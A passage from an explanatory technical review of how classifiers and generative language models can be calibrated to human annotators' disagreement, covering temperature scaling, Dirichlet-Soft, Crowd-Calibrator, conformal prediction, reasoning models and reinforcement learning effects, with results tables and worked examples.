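Dirichlet-Soft replaces the single temperature with a matrix of weights $W$ and a list of offsets $b$, so that the corrected probabilities are

$$q = \text{softmax}(Wz + b)$$

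With three labels, this requires fitting 12 numbers to the annotator distributions. Temperature scaling is the special case in which every offset is zero and $W$ only divides each logit by $T$. The extra numbers allow corrections that a temperature can't make. For example, if annotators choose neutral more often than the model predicts, Dirichlet-Soft can raise the probability of neutral on every item, which may change the model's top answer on some of them.

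The test on text used two models, RoBERTa-Large and DeBERTa-v3, already fine-tuned on MNLI. Tao and colleagues fitted each calibrator on half of the 3,113 inference items in ChaosNLI and tested it on the other half. In the table, ECE is annotator-label ECE, and log loss is the cross-entropy against the vote shares.

| Correction | Fitted to | ECE, RoBERTa | ECE, DeBERTa | Log loss, RoBERTa | Log loss, DeBERTa |
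|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.8% | 36.0% | 1.384 | 2.148 |
| Temperature scaling | Majority labels | 10.6% | 11.6% | 0.886 | 0.900 |
| Platt scaling | Majority labels | 11.2% | 12.4% | 0.875 | 0.896 |
| Separate temperature for each item | Majority labels | 11.4% | 13.1% | 0.883 | 0.900 |
| Dirichlet calibration | Majority labels | 11.6% | 12.7% | 0.889 | 0.895 |
| Temperature scaling | Smoothed majority labels | 4.2% | 2.7% | 0.873 | 0.881 |
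| Temperature scaling | One vote per item | 2.8% | 3.2% | 0.862 | 0.877 |
| Temperature scaling | All votes | 3.2% | 3.5% | 0.862 | 0.877 |
| Dirichlet-Soft | All votes | 2.6% | 3.2% | 0.839 | 0.836 |

### One vote per item is enough for a temperature

Fitting the calibrator to one random vote per item worked as well as fitting it to all 100. The loss on a random vote equals the soft-label loss on average, and the calibrator has only one parameter, so the chance errors in about 1,560 votes mostly cancel. On the image dataset CIFAR-10H, repeating the random draw five times gave temperatures that varied by about 0.04 around 3.17.

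One vote gave a slightly lower ECE than all the votes. Tao and colleagues suggest that the randomness may have helped, but chance is a more likely explanation, because the log losses are identical and a temperature fitted on the test items themselves scored 3.5% and 3.7%. On a test set of this size, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of 2 to 3 points, so the methods in the last four rows are close to the lowest score that can be expected.

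The vote has to come from a randomly chosen annotator, not from a majority label. In another test on CIFAR-10H, the annotator-label ECE of ordinary temperature scaling rose as the number of annotators per image grew. With one annotator, the "majority" label is that person's vote, so ordinary temperature scaling is the same as the one-annotation version. Each additional annotator makes the majority label a worse substitute for a random annotator's vote. A developer who already has five votes per item can avoid the problem without collecting more by keeping the individual votes.

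The calibration set can also be small. Gains from temperature scaling on annotator distributions levelled off with 5% to 10% of the calibration items, or roughly 80 to 160 items for ChaosNLI. That test used every available vote on each item, so it doesn't show whether 160 items with one vote each would be enough.

### What the majority-only version assumes

The majority-only version needs no individual votes, yet it removed most of the error that ordinary temperature scaling left. It relies on a guess about how much annotators disagree. A model that is almost certain about everything gives the majority label a probability near one when its answer is right and near zero when its answer is wrong, so the smoothing strength is close to the model's error rate. The method therefore works when the model errs about as often as annotators dissent, which is not guaranteed.

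On ChaosNLI the guess was good enough, though it gave temperatures of 4.40 and 6.15, higher than the 3.41 and 5.28 fitted to the votes. It failed for one classifier of skin-lesion images, where it gave a temperature of 3.98 and fitting to the votes gave 2.68. The guess reduced that classifier's ECE only from 17.0% to 15.5%, while the temperature fitted to the votes reduced it to 7.1%. A developer with no individual votes can't tell whether the guess will work, but could check cheaply by collecting one vote on each of a few hundred items.

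A fixed smoothing strength of 0.1 was even less reliable. It outperformed ordinary temperature scaling on ChaosNLI, with ECEs of 6.5% and 7.5%, but made both CIFAR-10H classifiers worse.

### Why flexible calibrators did no better with majority labels

Platt scaling, Dirichlet calibration and a separate temperature for each item are all more flexible than a single temperature, but when fitted to majority labels, all three had a slightly higher annotator-label ECE than it did. As with the artificial three-cluster dataset, a better fit to majority labels doesn't bring confidence closer to the annotators' votes. If the model's answers on a group of similar items match the majority label 75% of the time, but on average only 63% of annotators agree with them, extra parameters only bring the model's confidence closer to 0.75.

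The cleanest evidence comes from two Dirichlet calibrators of the same form with different targets. On RoBERTa, ECE was 11.6% with majority labels and 2.6% with annotator distributions. Tao and colleagues conclude that the target, not the calibrator's flexibility, limits calibration. This holds for confidence in the top answer, but flexibility also matters for the whole distribution once the target is right. Fitting temperature scaling to votes instead of majority labels lowered its log loss by 0.024 on RoBERTa and 0.023 on DeBERTa. Replacing temperature scaling with Dirichlet-Soft lowered log loss by another 0.023 and 0.041.

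Another calibrator uses a step function to map the model's confidence to the annotators' average share for the top answer. It had the lowest ECE of any calibrator on DeBERTa, 2.2%, but its log loss of 0.942 was worse than that of ordinary temperature scaling. Choosing a calibrator by ECE alone is therefore risky, because ECE doesn't measure how the remaining probability is divided among the other answers.

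### Simulated votes and selected items

Tao and colleagues used four benchmarks, but two of them, both made of skin-lesion images, have no real votes for individual images. They simulated nine annotators per image for one and five for the other, using estimates of how often dermatologists confuse each pair of conditions. The simulated votes depend only on the consensus diagnosis, so an obvious melanoma and a borderline one have the same expected split. The main result is that Dirichlet-Soft cuts annotator-label ECE by 55% to 87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. Both the smallest and largest reductions came from the skin-lesion benchmarks. On ChaosNLI the reductions were 76% and 73%.

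The ChaosNLI results are also limited because the calibration and test halves both consist of items selected for disagreement. A temperature suited to those items is probably too high for ordinary ones. If a model's logits for an unambiguous item are 8, 0 and 0, its confidence is above 0.999. Dividing the logits by DeBERTa's temperature of 5.28 lowers the confidence to 0.69, even if every annotator would choose the same label.

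*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) examined the opposite mismatch by comparing a temperature fitted to hard labels with one fitted to votes. The comparison covered six combinations of BERT-type model and ChaosNLI source, and three image classifiers on CIFAR-10H. The temperature fitted to hard labels had a worse soft Brier score in all nine cases, by 0.045 to 0.134 on ChaosNLI and by 0.002 to 0.003 on CIFAR-10H. Isotonic regression, which fits a step function for each label, gave the same pattern.

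The inference figures probably overstate the effect of the target. Dogah fitted the first temperature on a separate validation set and the second on half of ChaosNLI, so the items changed along with the labels. Dogah also fitted the second temperature by minimising the Brier score, the measure used for the comparison. If the target were the only difference, fitting to votes should normally make majority-label ECE worse, but it improved in five of the six inference cases, in one from 0.241 to 0.041. When Tao and colleagues fitted both temperatures on the same ChaosNLI items, the Brier scores differed by only about 0.02. Much of Dogah's larger gap therefore seems to come from fitting a temperature on one mix of items and using it on another. A developer should fit the temperature on a random sample of the texts the system will handle.

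Dogah also reports that the gap grows with model size on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. However, the gaps differ only slightly (0.045, 0.050 and 0.053), and the largest model was only 53% accurate there, compared with 75% for the smallest. On the MNLI part, the order was reversed.

### Why average error falls and item-level error barely changes

Scaling with a single temperature removed about nine-tenths of the annotator-label ECE on ChaosNLI. But temperature scaling barely lowered the average distribution error in the case study by Baan and colleagues, and Kohli found that it barely changed entropy correlation, which was 0.487 before scaling and 0.491 after. These results are compatible because ECE averages over many items, while the other two measures compare the model with the annotators item by item.

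The model discussed earlier, with 0.95 confidence on every item, is overconfident by 15 points on average when annotators all agree on half the items and 60% choose the majority label on the rest. With two labels, a temperature of about 2.1 lowers its confidence to 0.80 on every item, which removes the average gap. But the average item-level error stays at 20 points, because the error rises from 5 to 20 points on the clear items and falls from 35 to 20 on the disputed ones.

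The correction reduced error on the disputed items but increased it on the clear ones. The same effect explains why temperature scaling, in the experiment by Baan and colleagues, left fewer items with very large errors but also fewer with almost no error.

The log losses for ChaosNLI show this on real data. Annotation entropy is the same for every method, so differences in log loss equal differences in KL divergence from the votes. Fitting the temperature to votes instead of majority labels cut ECE by 7 to 8 points but KL by only about 0.02 nats, while soft-label training cut KL by 0.09 in Kohli's experiment. Ordinary temperature scaling had already achieved most of the KL reduction available from a temperature by lowering the extreme probabilities.

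Temperature scaling changes entropy correlation little because it applies the same temperature to every item, however much annotators disagree about it. Dividing the logits by a positive number can't change how items rank by uncertainty when there are two labels, though a few items can swap places when there are three. The near-identical correlations in Kohli's test are weak evidence on their own, since the fitted temperature was only about 1.05. A better test is whether temperature scaling can make up for training with label smoothing instead of soft labels. Kohli also applied it to the label-smoothing models, and the best of them reached a KL of 0.161 and an entropy correlation of 0.494, compared with 0.127 and 0.654 for soft-label training followed by temperature scaling.

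A correction that varies between items could in principle do better. Tao and colleagues' calibrator set a separate temperature for each item, using features such as the gap between the two highest probabilities. It performed poorly, but they fitted it only to majority labels, so the result doesn't show how well it would work if fitted to annotators' votes.

### Withholding answers

Some systems pass an item to a person when they are too uncertain, usually when confidence is not above a set threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of items answered, and should raise accuracy on the answered items. Temperature scaling hardly affects this trade-off, because it leaves the order of items by confidence nearly unchanged. In a hate-speech test in *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024), a model with a confidence threshold tuned to 90% accuracy answered 69%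 of posts with or without temperature scaling.

Crowd-Calibrator bases the decision on an estimate of how people would vote:

1. A base model, trained on majority labels, gives its probabilities for the text.
2. A second, smaller model, the crowd estimator, predicts the annotator distribution from the base model's internal representation of the text.
3. The system measures the distance between the two distributions, for example with the same formula as DistCE, and usually adds the entropy of the base model's probabilities.
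4. If the total is above a threshold, the system gives no answer. Otherwise it gives the base model's top label.

Suppose the crowd estimator correctly predicts the 62/25/13 split and the base model gives 0.991, 0.007 and 0.002. The distance between the two predictions is 0.37 and the base model's entropy is 0.06, for a total of 0.43. On a clear item where the crowd estimate is also near 0.99, the total would be below 0.1. The entropy term is needed when the base model also predicts 62/25/13. The distance would then be zero, and without the added entropy of 0.91 the system would answer even though people disagree.

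For natural language inference, Khurana and colleagues trained the crowd estimator on ChaosNLI's 100 votes per item. No hate-speech dataset they found had more than five votes per post, so they selected annotators from two other datasets who had each labelled more than 2,000 posts. They trained a small network to imitate each annotator and combined the networks' predictions.

The table compares Crowd-Calibrator with the base model's own confidence. Each score is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so ranking at random gives 0.5. The Crowd-Calibrator scores are those of the best reported variant on each test set.

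| Test set | Task | Base model's confidence | Crowd-Calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain and a second corpus | Hate speech | 0.781 | 0.779 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 0.569 | 0.617 |
| Founta | Hate speech | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| HateCheck | Hate speech | 0.556 | 0.830 |
| ChaosNLI | Inference | 0.672 | 0.756 |
| ANLI | Inference | 0.450 | 0.529 |
| WANLI | Inference | 0.629 | 0.635 |

On posts like those in its training data, the base model's confidence worked as well as the imitated annotators for choosing which ones to answer. Crowd-Calibrator helped most on ChaosNLI and HateCheck. At 90% accuracy on ChaosNLI, the model answered 36% of the items with Crowd-Calibrator and 8% with the confidence threshold. That test set has only 312 items, so 8% is about 26 answers. On ANLI, even the best variant was little better than guessing.

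Crowd-Calibrator's gains may not come from information about disagreement. On every set where it clearly won, the crowd estimator had learned from labelled texts that the base model never saw. A second classifier trained on the majority labels of those texts might also have caught many of the base model's errors. Khurana and colleagues did not test this or compare Crowd-Calibrator with a model fine-tuned directly on ChaosNLI's votes. They also picked the annotators and the distance measure that worked best on each unseen hate-speech set, which a developer couldn't do in advance.

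They tested a soft-label model on hate speech and found that its confidence was a worse guide to whether its answers were correct than the majority-label model's. At 95% accuracy, the soft-label model answered 32% of posts and the majority-label model answered 48%. The way they built the soft labels may explain this. They applied softmax to the vote counts, which gives a post with one vote the same target, 0.73, as a post with a two-to-one split. Posts in one of their two training sets had between one and five votes, so a less certain target could reflect either disagreement or a lack of annotators.

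Kohli cites a 2025 analysis by Xia and colleagues, which found that label smoothing makes a model's confidence less useful for deciding when to abstain. Smoothing holds down the top logit more on correct predictions than on wrong ones, so the two become harder to separate. Abstention depends on ranking items by uncertainty, and in Kohli's experiment this ranking kept improving until there were 20 to 50 votes per training item.

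Abstention needs more annotations than the other remedies and leaves more inputs unanswered. Crowd-Calibrator needs either around 100 votes per item on a small set of texts or a group of prolific annotators. The hate-speech experiment used 24 such annotators, who supplied at least 48,000 labels in total. At 95% accuracy, every method in that experiment left more than half the posts unanswered. Someone still has to decide about those posts, and a single reviewer's decision on a disputed post adds only one more vote.

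### Returning several labels

Conformal prediction gives the user a set of labels, chosen so that the correct one is in the set with a stated probability, the coverage. (This is a different quantity from coverage in abstention.) The developer picks an acceptable failure rate $\alpha$ and has $n$ calibration items with labels. The standard procedure is:

1. For each calibration item, record the probability that the model gave to the item's label.
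2. Sort these $n$ values and take the one in position $\alpha(n+1)$ from the bottom, rounded down, as the threshold.
3. For a new item, return every label whose probability is at least the threshold.

With 99 calibration items and a failure rate of 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest value. If new items come from the same source as the calibration items, the set contains the new item's label at least 90% of the time on average, no matter how poor the model is.

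The guarantee applies to the kind of label used in calibration. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) shows that sets calibrated on majority labels contain too few of the labels that annotators chose. Suppose every item is like the running example and a model predicts the 62/25/13 split exactly. With majority labels, every recorded value is 0.62, so the threshold is 0.62 and the set contains only entailment. This set always includes the majority label but covers only 62% of the votes, even if the developer asked for 80%. With one random vote per item, 13% of the recorded values are 0.13, 25% are 0.25 and the rest are 0.62. For 80% coverage the threshold falls to 0.25, and the set contains entailment and neutral, which together received 87% of the votes.

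Stutz and colleagues tested conformal prediction on images of skin conditions, with 1,949 cases and 419 possible diagnoses. Several dermatologists had ranked the plausible diagnoses for each case, and the researchers converted the rankings into a probability distribution over diagnoses. Prediction sets calibrated on the top diagnosis, with a coverage target of 73%, covered only 62% of that distribution. Their remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, calibrates on labels drawn from each case's distribution. With ten draws per case, it reached the 73% target, but the average set grew from 2.66 diagnoses to 4.57.

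One draw per case keeps the full guarantee, but coverage then depends on luck in the draws. More draws make coverage steadier but repeat each calibration case, which breaks an assumption of the standard proof. Stutz and colleagues can then prove only that the failure rate is at most twice the target rate. For a target coverage of 73%, the guarantee drops to 46%, although average coverage in their experiments stayed close to the target. Their second procedure nearly restores the full guarantee by setting aside part of the calibration data. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) restores it in full while using all the draws, by replacing p-values with e-values, another measure of statistical evidence.

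The procedure, like temperature scaling, can work with one random vote per calibration item, so its main drawback is less specific answers. How much that matters depends on the labels. A moderator can still infer from a set containing "hateful" and "offensive" that the post probably isn't normal, but a set with all three inference labels rules nothing out. The skin-condition study didn't test text classifiers, so it is unknown how much larger the sets would be for these tasks.

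The coverage guarantee is also an average over items, so it can have the same problem as temperature scaling. If half the items are clear and half are disputed, sets that include every vote on the clear items and 46% of the votes on the disputed ones meet a 73% target.

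## Studies of generative models

A classifier gives one probability per category. A generative model, such as the ones behind chatbots, writes text instead, so researchers have to choose how to read its uncertainty about a label. They mostly use three methods:

- Token probabilities: ask for a label and record the probability the model gives to the first token (a word or word fragment) of each possible label.
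- Repeated sampling: ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives each answer.
- Verbalised distribution: ask what share of people would choose each label, and read the numbers the model writes.

If the model answers immediately, the first two methods give the same distribution apart from sampling error, because each answer is a random draw from the token probabilities. They can differ if the model reasons before answering, or if the researcher samples at a temperature other than 1. At a temperature of 0.7, for example, a probability of 0.80 for one of two labels becomes 0.88. A verbalised distribution instead gives the model's estimate of how people would answer, so a model can put nearly all its probability on entailment and still predict that a third of people would disagree.

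### Models that describe a split but don't reproduce it

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, one choice per call. It chose A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave the right proportions, but the prompt had already stated them.

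Survey questions are a better test because the model has to supply the proportions itself. GPT-4o answered each of 100 questions from US opinion surveys as 100 personas who differed in age, income, party loyalty and other traits. By the DistCE formula, the combined answers had an average distance of 0.46 from the real responses. Asking for the whole distribution in a single request reduced the distance to 0.22. When the researchers repeated some persona-question pairs 50 times each, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of them.

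Raising the sampling temperature would not solve this. On some of the artificial tasks, the top two logits were 14 apart, so a 70/30 split would need a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting was 2. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) also notes that token probabilities are usually much more concentrated than human opinion.

In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models came closer to human responses when they stated a distribution than when researchers sampled their answers. Models trained on data about human behaviour tended to come closer when sampled. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second on sampled distributions and last on stated ones.

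### Sixty ways of asking about disagreement

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared the two methods on annotated text and tested whether reasoning improves the predictions. They used models of five sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters, in three modes: chat models answering directly, the same chat models reasoning step by step before answering, and reasoning models, which write out long reasoning by default. They obtained each model's distribution in two ways, each with and without five solved examples in the prompt, for a total of 60 settings.

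Models predicted whether annotators would call a Gab post hateful, whether they would find positive, negative or ambiguous emotion in a GoEmotions comment, and which of two chatbot replies they would find more helpful. Every task had two possible answers, and each of the three emotion categories counted as a separate dataset, making five in total. Each dataset had a random set of 1,000 items and a disputed set of 200, on which at least two annotators, and between a third and a half of them, chose the minority answer. The prompts included the annotation guidelines and an instruction to consider possible disagreement.

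The table shows how often the first option in each row beat the second. Distance is the gap between the predicted and actual share of annotators who answered yes.

| Comparison | Distance, random items | Majority-label F1, random items | Distance, disputed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised vs sampled distribution | 92.5% | 28.3% | 98.3% |
| Reasoning vs chat model | 62.0% | 36.0% | 18.0% |
| Chat model, step by step vs direct | 72.0% | 66.0% | 70.0% |
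| With vs without solved examples | 41.3% | 30.7% | 37.3% |

The first row overstates the advantage of verbalised distributions, because the two prompts asked different questions. The verbalised prompt asked what share of annotators would say yes, while the sampling prompt asked ten times for the label most annotators would choose. A perfect model would give the majority label all ten times, even on a 60/40 item. This difference probably also helped sampling predict majority labels better. Jang and colleagues' survey test doesn't have this flaw, and it also favoured the verbalised distribution.

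Solved examples usually helped on the Gab posts, but they never brought predictions closer to the annotators on the chatbot replies. Larger models were generally better, though size improved predictions of the majority label more consistently than predictions on disputed items.

### Reasoning models on disputed items

Reasoning models did worst where annotators were most divided, winning 18% of comparisons. The next table shows average distances on the disputed items for distributions verbalised without solved examples. Ni and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small classifier, on annotators' vote shares, using 1,250 to 2,000 training items per source.

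| | Chatbot replies | Gab posts | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Ambiguous emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models, direct | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.294 | 0.279 | 0.223 |
| Chat models, step by step | 0.202 | 0.207 | 0.237 | 0.217 | 0.193 |
| Reasoning models | 0.240 | 0.222 | 0.260 | 0.261 | 0.246 |
| ModernBERT | 0.094 | 0.246 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.138 |

Here the reasoning models were worse than chat models that reasoned step by step, but on four of the five datasets they were better than chat models that answered directly. So the 18% probably comes mainly from comparisons with step-by-step reasoning.

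A model that answered 50% every time would be off by at most 0.167 on these items, because the minority share was never below a third. Every generative model had a larger average error than that, so the models must often have predicted lopsided votes on items that split people almost evenly.

The same tendency can help on ordinary items, where annotators often agree, and the reasoning models did better in 62% of the comparisons on the random sets. They were not clearly worse at identifying which items people dispute. Ni and colleagues measured this with a correlation similar to entropy correlation, but with the variance of the votes, $p(1-p)$, in place of entropy. The reasoning models did better in 40% of those comparisons, and the difference was not statistically significant. Their correlation, averaged over model sizes, was higher than that of step-by-step chat models on four of the five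 datasets. The results are better evidence of overconfidence on disputed items than of a general failure to predict disagreement.

Results on the disputed sets can be misleading. ModernBERT had by far the lowest distance on the chatbot replies, 0.094, but on the random set its predicted variance had a correlation of only 0.003 with the annotators' variance, so its predictions didn't separate disputed pairs of replies from clear ones. A model that answered close to 50% on every pair would produce the same pattern.

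Fine-tuned classifiers did better on the other tasks. DeBERTa, which Ni and colleagues fine-tuned in the same way, had a variance correlation of 0.554 on the Gab posts and 0.530 on negative emotion, compared with 0.461 and 0.444 for the best generative models. Training on a few thousand items with several votes each helped more than using a much larger model, except on the chatbot replies, where the generative models' correlations reached 0.230.

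### Are calibration and predicting disagreement separate abilities?

Earlier research found that reasoning models express their confidence more accurately than chat models. Ni and colleagues reconcile this with their own results by calling calibration and predicting disagreement "orthogonal abilities". Their example is an item on which 60% of annotators choose one label. A model that predicts this label with 100% confidence has no calibration error, but its prediction does not show that 40% of annotators disagree.

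That holds only if the majority label counts as the correct answer. Against a randomly chosen annotator, the model is 40 points overconfident.

"Orthogonal" also suggests that the two are unrelated, which the study did not test because it never measured how well the models' confidence in their own answers matched their accuracy. They can be related. Kohli's hard-label classifier, for example, learned something about which items people dispute without seeing any vote shares. Still, doing well on one ability doesn't guarantee doing well on the other.

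### Did reinforcement learning cause the problem?

Ni and colleagues attribute the reasoning models' results to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers, for example to mathematics problems, and rewards correct ones. They suggest that training on problems with one right answer makes models worse at predicting several reasonable ones. The chat models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer.

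The models do not fit these categories well. Of the five reasoning models, only the largest, DeepSeek-R1, was trained with RLVR to become a reasoning model. DeepSeek made the other four by fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models on text written by R1, without further reinforcement learning. The 8-billion-parameter chat model, Tülu 3.1, did go through RLVR in its final training stage, so the comparison at that size is closer to the reverse of what the labels suggest.

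The study bases its causal claim on testing every combination of model size, prompt and method of reading the distribution. This controls for those settings but not for other differences in how developers trained the models. For verbalised distributions, the sampling temperature also differed. Chat models answered at temperature 0 and reasoning models at 0.6, which adds random variation to each number the reasoning models stated.

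Longer reasoning is an unlikely cause. Ni and colleagues made the reasoning models keep reasoning by replacing the marker that ends their reasoning with the word "Wait". This rarely changed the results significantly, and where it did, predictions improved. Step-by-step reasoning also helped in chat models, which is a much cleaner comparison because only the prompt changed.

The researchers also read the reasoning for 40 posts on which DeepSeek-R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 gave very different predictions. In 85% of cases, R1's reasoning focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while V3's considered people with different backgrounds. This plausibly explains how R1 reaches lopsided predictions, but not which part of its training is responsible.

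### Comparisons before and after training

Models released at several stages of training allow a more direct test. Jang and colleagues measured how far sampled answers were from stated targets, such as a fair coin, at each stage of OLMo-2:

| Stage | Average distance from target |
|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning on example answers | 0.321 |
| After training on preferred and rejected answers (DPO) | 0.411 |
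| After RLVR | 0.442 |

RLVR added the least error of the three steps. Extra training alone doesn't explain the increase, because a version of Qwen2.5 with further pre-training, mostly on code, did no worse than the original. Its instruction-tuned counterpart had an average distance of 0.540, compared with 0.203 for the original. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that first-token probabilities sharpened similarly at each stage. Neither experiment used texts on which annotators disagreed.

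*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) made a more controlled comparison of training methods by training copies of one Qwen3 model on identical data. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO both made calibration worse. However, the study scored confidence against correct answers, not against the level of disagreement among annotators.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side in everyday dilemmas where cultural values conflict, such as individual choice and loyalty to the group. Each dilemma had two reasonable answers. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions, including those on topics left out of training.

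Further training also made the models worse at choosing the other side's answer on request, and at identifying that answer. This could affect verbalised distributions, since estimating how many annotators dissent requires identifying the answer they would give. But the training answers all favoured one side, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when 60% of annotators favour one answer and 40% the other.

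No published study appears to have scored a general-purpose model against annotators on disputed items both before and after instruction or preference tuning.

### Why rewards for single answers favour certainty

The mathematics gives a reason to expect overconfidence from reinforcement learning even without such a study. Suppose annotators split 70/30 between A and B, and a model earns one point whenever its answer matches a randomly chosen annotator's. If it answers A with probability $p$, its expected reward is

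$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

The average reward is highest at $p = 1$, where the model always answers A and earns 0.70. Answering in proportion to the votes earns 0.58. A model trained on single random votes can learn the 70/30 split with cross-entropy, but with this reward it learns to answer A every time.

Preference tuning has a similar effect, though a penalty for moving away from the original model limits it. Dierking and colleagues give the standard result for the best possible model under that penalty:

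$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward, and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose 62% of people prefer one answer to another. In the usual model of preferences, the difference in reward is the log odds, $\log(0.62/0.38) = 0.49$. If the original model gave the two answers equal probability, the tuned model chooses the first 62% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99% at $\beta = 10$.

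These calculations apply to the answers a model gives. A verbalised distribution is a single piece of text, so a developer can reward the model for stating one that matches the annotators' votes.

### SHALA-LLM

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, tried this with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. For each training item, the model writes four distributions, and each one earns the reward

$$r = \tilde{H}(h)\,\bigl[1 - D_{\text{JS}}(\hat{p}, h)\bigr]$$

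where $h$ is the annotator distribution and $\hat{p}$ the distribution the model wrote. $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. $\tilde{H}$ is annotation entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, and Wu and colleagues include it to give disputed items more influence. Training then makes distributions that scored above the average of their group of four more likely.

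They trained on 65% of the SNLI and MNLI items in ChaosNLI and tested on 20%. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model with a reward equal to the probability it stated for the majority label.

| | Distance from annotators | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.375 | 60.3% | 0.473 |
| Majority-label reward | 0.477 | 69.9% | 0.650 |
| Annotator reward, no entropy weight | 0.192 | 73.6% | 0.686 |
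| Annotator reward with entropy weight | 0.181 | 76.8% | 0.758 |

The first two rows come closest to a before-and-after test of reinforcement learning on disputed items. Training on majority labels raised accuracy by nearly ten points but moved the stated distributions further from the annotators'. The decline was greatest on the most disputed items, where overlap with the annotators fell from 0.844 to 0.693 (1 means identical). However, this training was for one task, so the results may not apply to general instruction or preference tuning.

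Majority-label rewards don't always have this effect. They reduced the distance from 0.640 to 0.580 on emotion in podcast speech and from 0.681 to 0.542 on GoEmotions. The untrained model's predictions were much worse on these tasks, so learning which emotions people usually choose may have outweighed any increase in overconfidence. SHALA-LLM reduced the distances further, to 0.544 and 0.465.

The entropy weight probably contributes little, because the training method subtracts the average reward of each group of four and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the four distributions receive rewards of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 before weighting, a weight of 0.5 reduces them to 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, but the results after subtraction and division are the same as without the weight. The exception is items with almost no disagreement, where every weighted reward is close to zero and the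 model learns little or nothing.

The weighted version did better than the unweighted version on ChaosNLI but worse on GoEmotions, where its distance was 0.465 against 0.449. Wu and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance could explain much of both differences.

The SHALA-LLM study didn't include a comparison with the same model fine-tuned on the vote shares with an ordinary soft-label loss, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning has any advantage over this simpler method. On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, a 2022 method cited in the study had slightly better results than SHALA-LLM, with a distance of 0.181 versus 0.191 and an accuracy of 79.4% versus 77.5%, although the test items may have differed.

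In one of their examples, annotators split 45/17/38 between entailment, neutral and contradiction. Before training, the model put 100% on contradiction and wrote that there were no other valid readings. After training, its distribution was 20/50/30. This roughly halved the DistCE, from 0.62 to 0.33, but gave the most probability to neutral, the label that the fewest annotators chose.

### Confidence of models used as annotators

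Researchers increasingly use generative models to label data instead of people, and often ask for a confidence score with each label. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* tested what these scores predict. Seven models labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 task designs, which varied the order of the questions, the number of tweets per prompt and whether the prompt asked for confidence. The table gives the ECE of the stated confidence against four references.

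| Reference | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and design, another run | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Same model, another design | 0.050 | 0.059 |
| Human majority label | 0.160 | 0.111 |
| Individual human annotator | 0.218 | 0.163 |

The confidence scores predicted whether a model would repeat its own label better than they predicted whether a person would agree with it. GPT-5.4's confidence in its offensive-language labels averaged 92.5%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) against individual annotators was 0.185, or 18.5 percentage points. Because agreement can't exceed 100%, underconfidence can account for at most 7.5 of those points, so most of the error was overconfidence.

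Asking for confidence raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 percentage points. Putting six tweets in a prompt instead of one lowered average confidence in offensive-language labels by 6.6 points. A confidence threshold chosen for one prompt design may therefore not work for another.

GPT-5.4, released in 2026, is among the newest models compared with annotators in this way. There appear to be no similar tests of models released in the second half of that year.

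Different models can also be confident in opposite answers. GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%, so on average they disagreed on at least 21% of them. Their stated confidence in these labels averaged 94% and 86%, respectively. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, found a similar pattern when four models judged whether a fixed procedure could check a rule. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but often contradicted each other on regulatory text. But the prompts did not allow hedging, which partly explains the firm answers.

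Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, asked eight models to score texts from 0 to 100 for qualities such as politeness and hate speech. They counted an answer as correct if it fell within a set tolerance of the human rating, for example 10 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' stated confidence ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. Confidence estimated by repeated sampling had a higher ECE for seven of the eight models. Token probabilities, available for four models, had the lowest ECE, between 0.18 and 0.23.

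This ranking differs from the one for predicting annotator distributions, but the tasks also differ. When a model writes a score, its probability may be spread over 70, 72 and 75, all of which could be within the tolerance. Token probabilities would then give lower confidence only because the scale has many values. Confidence that a score is close to the human rating also doesn't estimate how many annotators would agree.

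Poor calibration can distort research that relies on models' confidence scores. In a study of US central bank minutes, human labels gave a slope of 0.086 between changes in consumer prices and the policy stance of the text. GPT-5-nano's labels gave a slope of 0.048, and keeping only those with stated confidence above 90 reduced it to 0.026.

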